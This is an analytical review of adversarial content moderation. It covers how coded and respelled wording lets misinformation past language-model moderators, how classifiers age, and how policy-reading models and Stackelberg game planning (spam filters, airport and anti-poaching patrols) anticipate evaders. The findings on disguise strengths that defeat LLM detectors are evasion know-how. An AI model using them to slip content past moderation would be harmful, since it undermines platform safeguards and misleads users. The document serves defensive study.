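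The gain lasts until evaders establish another mild disguise. If the platform takes 20 days to learn each new disguise and evaders then take 10 days to establish the next, reach averages 0.39 over the cycle. The average would fall to 0.33 if the platform learned in 5 days, or if it still took 20 days but evaders needed 40 to find wording that worked. A filter that recognises a general type of disguise may delay evaders in this way, because they then have to change more than a single word.

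How well a disguise works also depends on what readers already know. A new code may confuse most people at first and become common knowledge a month later, but once a large public audience understands it, moderators can learn it too. The trade-off between being understood and avoiding moderation therefore mainly affects people who want a large audience. A small group can avoid it by agreeing on a code in private, since all its intended readers will understand the code.

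Fillies and colleagues tested the idea with 20 false statements about Covid-19. They altered each one using seven kinds of disguise at five strengths, which gave 700 items. Seven language models served both as detectors, judging whether a statement contained misinformation, and as stand-ins for readers, trying to reconstruct the original words.

As statements were disguised more heavily, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and understanding fell significantly in 33. It took an average of 2.7 code words to get half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 (the paper's appendix gives 3.7). But after a single code word, the model could reconstruct the original only 40% of the time, so unfamiliar code words made statements hard to understand before they made them hard to detect. The model could still read most respelled words,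 but it also still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the greatest strength of respelling.

The experiment had no human readers, so it can't show at what level of disguise people stop understanding the text. Someone whose community uses a code every day would probably understand it much better than a model seeing it for the first time. The test also covered only one topic in English, and each trend was based on six levels of disguise, including the plain text. The results support the general shape of the trade-off better than any particular threshold.

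### How fast language classifiers age

A filter's training data can become outdated even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Justen and colleagues studied about 256,000 comments that readers submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on the others. F1, a score combining precision and recall, fell by up to 0.31 on later comments, and it could drop substantially within four months.

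Classifiers trained on later comments lost little or no performance when tested on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that news stories build on older ones, so old vocabulary stays in use as new words arrive. If so, a platform should keep some of its old labels when the vocabulary changes, because some people will keep using the old insults.

Justen and colleagues also trained a classifier only on comments from the first year. Its F1 fell from 0.66 in November 2019 to 0.47 in June 2020. The F1 of a comparison classifier, trained partly on comments from these later months, fell from 0.69 to 0.57. Much of the decline therefore affected both classifiers, perhaps because the later comments were harder to judge. But the gap between them grew from 0.04 to 0.10 as words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" entered the discussion. The comparison classifier was also trained mostly on older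 comments, so the gap may understate the effect of ageing.

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found that the performance classifiers lost on newer posts varied widely across five collections in four languages. They trained the language models RoBERTa and BERT further on labelled posts, and compared dividing the training and test posts at random with dividing them by date. Dividing by date lowered RoBERTa's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 100) by 17 points on English tweets that spanned 33 months, but by only half a point on tweets from a single ten-day period. But BERT lost less than one point on Chinese posts spanning eight years. Those posts all concerned sexism, and Jin and colleagues suggest that a narrower range of topics may have made the classifier less sensitive to time.

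They also tested a model that received only an instruction to identify abuse, with no labelled examples. On the 33-month collection, it scored 64 with the random split and 71 on the latest tweets. The latest tweets were no harder for this model, which suggests that outdated training caused RoBERTa's drop. On those tweets, RoBERTa scored 66, below the instructed model, but 75 with extra training on 11 other collections of hateful or toxic posts. On the ten-day collection, the instructed model scored 71 and RoBERTa scored 88, so not relying on old labelled examples didn't make up for the instructed model's lower accuracy there.

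In a more recent study, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and also found that performance changed over time, but the cause is less clear. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its score on other posts hardly changed. Its training data extended to October 2023, so it had probably seen language from the whole period. The later hateful posts may have been subtler, or the model may have seen fewer examples of the newer usage.

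In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that had the same meaning. GPT-4o's classification changed between the original and altered sentences in about 9% of the pairs. The models' rankings on standard collections of hateful posts didn't predict which would do best on the posts from 2017 to 2022. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, reports that earlier studies found sharp drops in performance when classifiers were applied to posts far from their training period. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) write that fixed tests can understate how vulnerable a moderation system is to users who keep adapting.

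### Whether a written policy can replace new labels

A language model that applies a written policy could reduce the number of new labeled examples a platform needs. The platform can edit the policy's text when its rules change, and the model may be able to interpret unfamiliar expressions from context or from what it learned about language in training.

Language models may recognize new coded wording better than simple trained classifiers do. Firoozfar and colleagues gave three recent language models four example posts and asked them to identify coded language. The models were right 79% to 82% of the time. Two simple classifiers, each trained on about 1,600 labelled posts, were right 68% of the time when tested on search terms missing from their training data. These classifiers counted words or short strings of letters, so a stronger trained model might have done better. Adding descriptions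 of 11 types of disguise raised the language models' accuracy to 83% or 84%. These descriptions may stay useful longer than a list of code words, because a new code can use an old type of disguise.

Changes in policy appear harder to handle. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese platform. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. New exemptions then changed the correct label for 10,000 posts, although the posts stayed the same.

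A model with further training on labelled posts averaged about 77% precision and recall under the original policy and 65% under the new one. A model given only the policy dropped less, from about 50% to 46%, but scored much lower than the trained model under both policies.

Lu and colleagues, some of whom work for the platform, propose a third method. It keeps a library of 40,000 labelled posts, finds the 16 most similar to each new post, and chooses a label by a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. When the policy changed, the researchers updated the labels in the library without retraining any model. Precision and recall fell only from about 84% to 83%.

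That avoids retraining, but someone still has to decide which labels to change. If the library contained the same share of affected posts as the whole collection, about 8,000 of its labels needed changing. The trained model probably received none of the new labels, which would bias the comparison in the library's favor.

Detailed written rules can guide a model about as well as examples. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with the researchers' own labels. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the detailed rules. With ten earlier decisions for each type of violation instead, it had an F1 of 0.59 and cost almost three times as much. Adding the detailed rules to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, because the rules included exceptions.

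Some models don't respond well to a new policy. Llama Guard, a Meta model for detecting unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts using its own list of harms. With Bluesky's policy it reached 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of the general model it was built from. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model to interpret whatever policy it receives. In the developers' own evaluation, it matched or beat models about a hundred times larger across seven kinds of harm.

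Cost is another reason to keep the simpler layers. Gemma 4, a model that Majumdar and colleagues ran on their own computers, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. Bluesky users wrote 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or about 2,600 a minute, so checking them all would take 53 such set-ups running constantly. Using Gemini instead would cost roughly $46,000 a day at the prices in the study. A platform can reduce the cost by sending only doubtful posts to the language model, but it will then miss any abuse that the simpler layers pass as harmless.

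Majumdar and colleagues say that the effect of policy changes on these models remains an open question. The models were also newer than the posts they judged, so the test doesn't show how well a model handles wording that appears after its training.

Editing the policy can reduce the number of labels needed for training, but a platform still needs labels to check whether a policy-reading model works. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of the random posts, or about 27, to be violations. Gemini caught 67% of them, but with so few violations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 81%. To measure that share to within five percentage points, reviewers would need about 340 violations, which means reading some 12,600 random posts. They would have to collect a new sample after any major change in users' wording.

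### What a platform's own figures leave out

Platforms often publish a proactive detection rate, which is the share of the violating posts they acted on that they found before any user reported them. Suppose users write 1,000 abusive posts. The filter finds 90, users report another 10, and nobody acts on the other 900. The proactive rate is 90%, even though the platform acted on only 100 of the 1,000 posts. If users switch to new code words and both detections and reports fall by half, the rate stays at 90%.

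Appeal figures have a similar gap. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, receives 100 appeals and restores 40 posts, it has admitted to errors in 4% of its removals. The true error rate could be higher, because some people who wrote the other 900 posts may have thought an appeal was pointless. The people most likely to use coded words to avoid wrongful removal may also be those who have given up on appeals.

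Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as a public data stream, so outsiders can check individual decisions. Majumdar and colleagues collected 11.9 million labels from March to December 2025, about one for every 96 posts, though a label doesn't always mark a separate post. To assess how many labels were correct and how many violations received none, they reviewed four samples of 1,000 posts each.

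Researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 84% were violations. The sample gave equal weight to nine types of label, so the other 16% isn't Bluesky's overall error rate. They also judged 35% of 1,000 unlabelled posts to be violations, but these posts were chosen for their similarity to labelled ones. Bluesky therefore missed many posts similar to those it had labelled, though the violation rate among all unlabelled posts is far lower. The researchers found no violations in 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news media and government bodies, and Bluesky had flagged none of them.

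The random sample gives the best estimate of how much Bluesky missed. In that sample, Bluesky's system caught 12% of the violations and wrongly flagged no posts. Gemini caught 67%, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Across a million similar posts, Gemini would find about 18,000 violations and wrongly flag about 15,000 posts, while Bluesky's system would find about 3,200 and wrongly flag very few. Bluesky may have accepted the misses to avoid wrongful removals, so Gemini's higher F1 doesn't prove that its decisions would suit the platform better.

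The researchers did the reviewing, and Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its moderators follow, so some of the disagreements may reflect different readings of the policy. A single review also can't show whether the filter is becoming less accurate over time. To find out, a platform would have to draw a new random sample every few months and have reviewers judge it under the current policy. After a policy change, reviewers would also need to judge the new sample under the old policy, because otherwise a stricter rule could look like a rise in abuse.

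## Planning for an opponent's reply before deployment

A platform that updates its filter after users invent a new code word always lags behind them. It could instead work out, before deployment, how an opponent would respond to each possible defence, and then choose the defence that does best after that response. Game theorists have developed this approach for guards and patrols, and other researchers have applied it to spam filters.

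In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and replies. In a Stackelberg security game, the side that commits first is a defender with more targets than guards. Any fixed assignment would leave some targets permanently open, so the defender commits to a random schedule that sets the share of time each target is guarded. The attacker watches long enough to learn these shares, then picks the best target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

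### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets: A, worth 4 to the attacker, and B, worth 1. The attacker gains nothing by attacking a guarded target, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard spends a share c of the time at A and the rest at B, the attacker expects to gain 4(1 − c) by attacking A or c by attacking B.

| Time at A | Time at B | Expected gain at A | Expected gain at B | Defender's expected loss |
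|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 80/20 schedule is best because the attacker gains the same 0.8 at either A or B. Spending more time at A would raise the attacker's gain at B above 0.8, and spending less would raise the gain at A above 0.8.

The defender could publish these percentages without losing anything, but has to keep each day's assignment secret. An attacker who knew the assignment would always strike the unguarded target, gaining 1 on 80% of days and 4 on the rest, or 1.6 on average.

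The usual solution to such a game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Sinha, Fang and colleagues, in *Stackelberg Security Games*, define it by three conditions:

- The attacker chooses a target with the highest expected gain under the defender's schedule.
- If several targets tie, the attacker chooses the one that is best for the defender.
- No other schedule would give the defender a better result, given that the attacker replies in this way.

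A standard method for finding it, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006, has four steps:

1. Pick a target and assume that the attacker will choose it.
2. Consider only schedules under which no other target is more attractive. Among these, find the one that minimises the defender's loss from an attack on the chosen target.
3. Repeat this for every target.
4. Keep the schedule with the smallest loss.

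The attacker will choose A only if the guard spends at most 80% of the time there, and B only if the guard spends at least 80% of the time at A. In both cases, the loss is smallest at exactly 80%. Solving larger games requires shortcuts. Sinha and colleagues mention a model of airport passenger screening with more than 10³³ possible assignments.

The rule that ties are broken in the defender's favour looks odd, since an attacker has no reason to help the defender. It makes no difference in the example, where the defender loses 0.8 from an attack on either target. But Sinha and colleagues give another example, with two guards and four targets, in which the attacker is indifferent among all four at equilibrium. The defender would lose 0.5 on average from an attack on the first target and 4.67 from an attack on the fourth, but the rule assumes that the attacker chooses the first. The usual justification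 is that the defender can guard the first target very slightly less, so that the attacker strictly prefers it. This works only if the attacker notices very small differences.

Some attackers may not observe the schedule, for instance because the guards work undercover. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) proved that a Stackelberg schedule, which is planned for an observant attacker, is still a best reply to one who moves without observing it, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets in one shift can also cover any part of that group. This result often fails when attackers can strike several targets at once.

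### How the schedule ages

None of these calculations used records of past attacks. A fraud filter loses value as thieves learn to get around it, but the 80/20 schedule already assumes that the attacker knows the schedule. An and Tambe note in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* that the defenders of airports and similar sites may follow one set of probabilities for months. These defenders traditionally haven't used machine learning to update the probabilities because attacks are too rare to learn from.

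The schedule still depends on what the targets are worth. If B is really worth 2, the attacker can gain 1.6 there under the 80/20 schedule, doubling the defender's loss from 0.8. The best schedule is now 67/33, which would reduce the loss to 1.33. Of the 0.8 increase, 0.53 is unavoidable because there is more to steal, and the other 0.27 comes from using the outdated schedule.

If terminal B becomes more valuable because an airline moves its flights there, the defender can recalculate the same day, without waiting for labels. But if the defender has misjudged what attackers want, there may be no sign of the mistake until an attack happens, so a lack of attacks doesn't show that the estimated values are right.

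### Allowing for wrong estimates

The defender can handle this uncertainty by assuming several types of attacker and giving each a probability. ARMOR, a system that schedules checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, does this. Suppose B is worth 1 to some attackers and 2 to others, and the defender wants the lowest average loss. The 80/20 schedule remains best unless more than two thirds of attackers value B at 2, in which case 67/33 is best. With many targets and types, the calculation becomes very hard. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation.

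A defender who can't put probabilities on the types can use a range of values instead. If B is worth anything from 1 to 2, the 67/33 schedule limits the loss to 1.33. But the loss is still 1.33 if B is worth only 1, compared with 0.8 under the 80/20 schedule. A compromise is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the actual loss and the loss under the schedule that would have been best in hindsight. Spending about 75.6% of the time at A keeps regret to at most 0.18 for any value in the range.

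Attackers may also differ in how much risk they tolerate. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) modelled attackers who dislike uncertain gains. In experiments based on wildlife-protection data, more cautious attackers spread their attacks over more targets, so the defender had to distribute patrols differently.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The equilibrium assumes that the attacker always finds the best target. Quantal response is a model in which better targets are more likely choices but mistakes happen. If U_t is the attacker's expected gain at target t, the probability of attacking it is:

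P(t) = exp(λ · U_t) / Σ_k exp(λ · U_k)

The sum covers all targets, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks those with higher expected gains. Under the 50/50 schedule, the expected gains are 2 at A and 0.5 at B. With λ = 0, the attacker chooses at random. With λ = 1, 82% of attacks are on A, and with λ = 5, almost all are.

Mistakes matter most when the attacker expects the same payoff from either target. Suppose B is still worth 1 to the attacker, but the defender would lose 3 from an attack there. The equilibrium schedule is still 80/20, with an expected loss of 0.8, because it assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose A. A quantal attacker splits evenly between tied targets, whatever the value of λ. Half of the attacks then target B, where the expected loss is 2.4, so the average loss is 1.6.

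If λ is 2, the defender does best by guarding A 71% of the time. This makes A more attractive to the attacker, draws attacks away from B and lowers the average loss to 1.44. But a flawless attacker would always choose A, and the defender would then lose 1.16 instead of 0.8.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a plan helps when the defender misjudges the attacker. In its simulated game, a defender places decoys in a computer network and an attacker chooses which machine to attack. The study compared the standard equilibrium with plans designed for a quantal attacker, across every combination of six assumed values of λ, six true values and four versions of the game. The quantal plan did better than the equilibrium in all 144 cases.

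The gains were small in the main game, which had 16 machines, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. The gains of 46% to 175% in the paper's abstract come from a separate set of 25 games, each with its own scaling of payoffs, so readers can infer little from them about the size of the benefit in the main game. Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest and stress the consistency of the result.

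The researchers trace the advantage to ties. The standard plan left five machines equally attractive to the attacker and relied on the attacker choosing the one that suited the defender. Such ties are likely because networks often contain identical machines. The extra loss can also be much larger than in the main game. When the researchers scored the machines' vulnerabilities with an older system, the standard plan had a predicted loss of 63, but the defender lost about 80 against quantal attackers. With a plan designed for λ = 2, the defender lost about 66 against the attacker it was designed for.

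The researchers then tried 18 attackers, most of whom didn't follow the quantal formula. The plan for λ = 2 did better than the standard plan against 12, roughly tied against two, and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four. Those four usually or always attacked the single best target, as the standard plan assumes. All the attackers were simulated, and none learned from experience.

### Building a filter that expects evasion

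With a spam filter, the defender commits to a rule for separating spam from ordinary mail, and the spammer replies by changing the message. The most important factor is how much the spammer loses by making each change, and researchers have made quite different assumptions about this.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigned a separate penalty to each change a spammer could make to a message. In the simplest test, the spammer lost 1 point for each innocent word added and gained 20 points if the message got through, so up to 20 words were worth adding. The spammer looked for the additions that would get past an ordinary filter for the fewest points. For each message that looked innocent, the improved filter identified the spam messages that a spammer would have disguised in exactly this way, and added their probability to the estimate that the message was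 spam.

In a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

These results are close to a best case, because the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the improved filter was designed to counter. Each side also knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call such perfect knowledge unrealistic, though they also show that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer a simple filter.

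When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the two never reached a stable state. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them, and the words then stopped indicating spam. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as retraining can oscillate under strong negative feedback.

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) assumed that an email sender's penalty for changing a message grows with the square of the change's size, so small edits carry a small penalty and thorough rewriting a large one. Their method chooses the filter that will perform best after the sender has made the changes that benefit the sender most. They trained filters on samples of 400 messages from the oldest part of four email collections, then tested them on later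 mail in chronological order.

On three collections, each spanning several years, the two best versions of the method beat standard filters. On the fourth, which covered only a few months of 2007, the methods did about equally well, probably because the spam had hardly changed. Across all four collections, one version was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in five. As the training samples grew, the method's advantage shrank and the extra computing time increased.

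The test shows that planning for evasion helped with several years of real drift. This is stronger evidence than a test against a simulated spammer, because real people wrote the later spam. But they wrote it in response to other filters, so the test doesn't show how spammers would have responded to these ones.

### When honest people adapt too

Hardt and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification* (2015), studied a more general problem, in which anyone may change how they appear to get a better decision. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and people who know it change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the decision-maker knows that cost.

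Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their apparent score by up to 10 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 70, only applicants with true scores of at least 60 can reach it, so the decisions are correct. But honest applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to spend money or effort on an improvement that gives the lender no new information.

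Hardt and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result for one class of cost functions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that this class is unrealistic because it requires that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other be free in at least one direction. That may be reasonable for a single score, which people can lower at no cost, but rewriting a message usually has some cost for a spammer in either direction. The paper therefore allows more general costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best rule can also take too much computation.

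A wrong estimate of the cost of raising a score can ruin the plan. Suppose all good applicants have a true score of 60, all bad ones have 59, and the lender expects applicants to raise their scores by at most 10 points. The threshold of 70 then separates them perfectly. But if the actual cost is 10% lower than the lender thought, applicants can gain 11 points, and the lender approves everybody. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in the estimate can make a rule useless in the worst case. They propose specifying a set of plausible costs and choosing the rule whose worst result over that set is best. They designed this method for decisions such as public policy, where one bad round may be unacceptable and the rule cannot be adjusted afterwards.

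### Moves missing from the model

The main objection to all these methods is that an opponent may do something the model doesn't include. Suppose attackers discover a third target, C, worth 3, which the defender never considered. The guard spends no time there, so the defender loses 3. If the defender had included C, the best schedule would have lost only 1.71. A wider range of values for A and B would not have helped, because every schedule for those two targets leaves C unguarded.

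Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that opponents are resourceful and unpredictable, so people will always need to intervene regularly, including by adding new features for the filter to examine. A filter designed to handle spammers who add words can't catch text inside an image until somebody gives it a way to read images.

With robust methods, a defender doesn't have to foresee an invention if its effects stay within the range the plan allows for. A program that rewrites spam automatically may be new, but it makes word changes easier, and a filter can allow for that if it was designed for both easy and difficult changes. A plan that covers near-optimal or mistaken replies will similarly protect against some behaviour that nobody predicted. Robust plans do worse in some cases, as when the 67/33 schedule loses 1.33 where 80/20 would have lost 0.8, and they don't protect against a target or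 type of change that is missing from the model.

Some methods learn the attacker's preferences by trying different schedules and observing how the attacker responds. Sinha and colleagues describe one that is guaranteed to find the best schedule after a manageable number of trials. It needs attacks to learn from, so it is better suited to preventing poaching than terrorism. It also means the defender again depends on feedback.

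A defender can also keep part of the guard's time for places the model leaves out. If the guard spends 10% of the time elsewhere, the best split of the remaining 90% is 78% at A and 12% at B, and the expected loss at the known targets rises from 0.80 to 0.88. In return, the defender might discover C before attackers have used it many times.

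## Checking in the field how opponents really respond

The schedules from these calculations are only as good as their assumptions about attackers. Several agencies have used such schedules. ARMOR, which scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, went into service in August 2007. Sinha and colleagues list two later systems: IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, directs park rangers to places where poachers are likely to have set snares.

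### Judging a system that meets few attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence on ARMOR. In a mathematical comparison, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. But the comparison used the same attacker model that had produced the schedule, so it couldn't reveal a mistake in that model. In laboratory games, ARMOR's schedules also did better than choosing with equal probability under every condition tested, though the players were not terrorists.

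The airport's records are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, which led to five arrests, but nobody knows how many weapons got through. Before ARMOR, the police had staffed only one checkpoint a day. A larger budget then let them staff several, so they would probably have found more weapons under any schedule.

Most of the evidence on PROTECT is about the patrols. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that predictable patterns disappeared from the Boston schedule and that valuable sites received more patrols. This shows that crews followed the plan, but not how an attacker would have responded. However, a Coast Guard team playing the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved.

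Deterrence may be the main benefit of such systems, and it is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. Suppose an airport would face one attempt every ten years on average. The probability of five years without an attempt would be 61% if the new schedule had no effect and 78% if it halved the rate of attempts, so five quiet years are almost no evidence either way. Switching the schedule off on some days would give a comparison, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst. *Security Applications* (2009) notes that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible for systems such as ARMOR and IRIS, and that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem.

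### Predicting snares from incomplete records

Poachers set snares often enough that researchers can measure their behaviour. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) studied two national parks in Uganda, Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They divided each park into 1 km by 1 km cells and each year into three-month periods. Over six years, rangers found signs of poaching in 14.3% of the records for Murchison Falls, 4.7% for Queen Elizabeth and 0.36% for Srepok.

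A record of poaching is reliable, because rangers found a snare or some other sign. A record of no poaching may only mean that they walked past a well-hidden snare. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove about 10% of snares in a related paper, so false negatives must be common. PAWS allows for them as follows:

1. Make several copies of the training records. From each copy, delete the negative records of cells that rangers patrolled less than a certain distance, using a different distance for each copy. Keep all the positive records.
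2. Train a model on each copy, using facts such as animal density, the distance to roads and villages, and how much rangers patrolled the cell in the previous period.
3. Combine the models, giving each the weight that produced the best predictions on records held out from training.

A model trained on a strictly filtered copy of the data has fewer but more trustworthy negatives. Filtering and weighting raised AUC, for which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, by 0.10 on average. The version of PAWS that also estimates its own uncertainty was trained on three years of data and tested on the fourth. Its AUC averaged 0.70 in Murchison Falls, 0.72 in Queen Elizabeth and 0.78 in Srepok. These scores measure how well the model predicts what rangers will find, because snares that nobody found count as negatives in the test too.

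This experience also becomes less useful over time, as parks hire more rangers, prices for illegal goods rise, and logging changes the landscape. The researchers had up to 18 years of records for each park but used only recent ones, because older records were less useful for prediction.

### Planning routes under uncertainty

PAWS then plans patrols that start and end at a ranger post and fit within a limited time. Let g be the predicted chance of finding poaching in a cell for a given amount of patrolling, and ν the uncertainty of that prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value of patrolling the cell is:

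g − β · g · ν

The planner sets β between 0 and 1, and a higher β means more caution. Suppose one cell has g = 0.30 and, because rangers have rarely been there, ν = 0.8, while a familiar cell has g = 0.20 and ν = 0.1. With β = 0, the planner prefers the first cell. With β = 1, the cells' values fall to 0.06 and 0.18, so the planner prefers the second.

According to the paper's abstract, allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. That figure comes from a calculation and was not tested in the field. The researchers scored both kinds of plan with the formula above, which penalises uncertainty, so a plan designed to maximise that score is almost certain to do at least as well as one that isn't. In the example, the cautious choice scores three times as high on this formula but has a lower predicted chance of finding a snare.

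Caution also has a drawback if poachers adapt, because it keeps rangers away from the places they know least about, where the records would never show that poachers had moved in. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could instead use the same uncertainty estimates to send some patrols into poorly known areas and improve the data.

### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

The first field trial of this kind of prediction, in Queen Elizabeth, compared one month of patrols with historical averages and had no control group. Xu and colleagues consider it inconclusive. A second trial there compared areas of high and low predicted risk, but only 9% of the areas were high-risk.

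For the later tests, the researchers chose areas of high, medium and low predicted risk that rangers had seldom patrolled, and did not tell the rangers which was which. In Srepok they picked five blocks of nine square kilometres for each level, partly by the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads. The tests compared levels of predicted risk, and no group of rangers continued with their usual patrols. The table gives the number of cells where rangers found poaching, out of the cells they patrolled.

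| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences were statistically significant in both parks, but the Ugandan result is weaker than it looks. Rangers in Murchison Falls walked about 5 km per high-risk cell and 2 to 2.5 km per cell elsewhere, and more searching finds more snares. Per 100 km walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. But that measure understates poaching in high-risk cells, because rangers searched them more and repeat finds in the same cell don't count. The rangers' preference for high-risk areas also suggests that the model had partly learned what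 they already knew.

In Srepok, rangers searched areas at all three risk levels about equally, so the first test there is better evidence that the model can distinguish riskier places from safer ones. But its significance test treated neighbouring cells as independent, and one group of poachers may lay snares across several of them.

During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the two or three hundred they said they usually removed. But the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016, and that month had no comparison group. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month but in only 19 test cells over the whole first test, so at least 13 of the 32 were outside the test areas. The tests support the predictions, but they didn't try out the planned routes or measure whether poaching fell.

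### Whether patrols deter poachers or move them

To find out how poachers respond to patrols, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, analysed records from the two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016. Earlier studies had often compared finds before and after a change in patrolling, without allowing for the fact that rangers find less when they search less. The new analysis separated the two effects:

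log-odds of finding poaching in cell i = a_i + β · current patrolling + γ · earlier patrolling

The constant a_i measures how attractive cell i is to poachers. The coefficient β measures how much more rangers find when they search more. A negative γ means that rangers find less in cells they patrolled more before, given the same amount of searching now.

The researchers then replaced earlier patrolling with earlier finds of poaching in their model. Poachers rarely meet rangers, and only 111 of 89,491 observations in Queen Elizabeth were direct encounters with poachers. But poachers notice when a snare is gone. The table converts the coefficients for that park into changes in the odds of finding poaching when a variable increases by one standard deviation.

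| Earlier period | Later period | More patrolling earlier | More finds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | −15% | −13% |
| 3 months | 3 months | −7% | −9% |
| 1 year | 1 month | −20% | −26% |
| 1 year | 3 months | −4% | −17% |
| 1 year | 1 year | −26% | −40% |

All the effects point towards deterrence, but some are small. In a cell with a 4.7% chance of a find, a 7% reduction in the odds lowers the chance to 4.4%.

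The results for neighbouring cells were the opposite. In the 2020 analysis, more finds in the surrounding cells were associated with 47% to 75% higher odds of poaching in the next period, depending on how wide an area counted as neighbouring. Finds are a poor test of displacement, though, because poachers who are active in an area may set snares in several cells. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) used patrolling in the surrounding cells instead. The odds of poaching roughly doubled with more patrolling in the nearest cells, and rose by 48% and 68% with more patrolling in two wider areas.

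These increases are much larger than the reductions in the patrolled cell, but subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because a typical change in patrolling across eight or more neighbours involves far more walking than a typical change in one cell. The analysis therefore can't show whether patrols reduce poaching in the park as a whole, which Xu and colleagues leave as an open question. They also cite a study that looked for park-wide deterrence in four protected areas and found it in only one.

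There are several reasons to doubt that the patrols caused all of these changes:

- Rangers decide where to patrol. If a tip-off sends them to an area where poaching is increasing, later finds nearby may reflect the same increase. The constant a_i removes lasting differences between cells but not temporary ones.
- Patrols remove snares that rangers might otherwise have found in the next period. Finds would then fall even if poachers set as many snares as before.
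- Each cell's constant comes from the same few years as the effect. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in one year out of seven, purely by chance. Every year after the find is then a year without one, so the find seems to have deterred poachers. This bias is greatest with few periods, and the yearly comparison, which has the fewest, shows the largest effect of finds.

The Murchison Falls results may not independently confirm those from Queen Elizabeth. The coefficients are almost identical to three of the five sets for Queen Elizabeth, although the periods differ in length in two cases. Two parks with such different terrain and poaching rates would be unlikely to match so closely, which suggests a possible error in the data or the table. The 2020 paper gives no standard errors. The 2021 paper, which covers only Queen Elizabeth, reports that the effects of patrolling within a cell are statistically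 significant but gives no such test for neighbouring cells.

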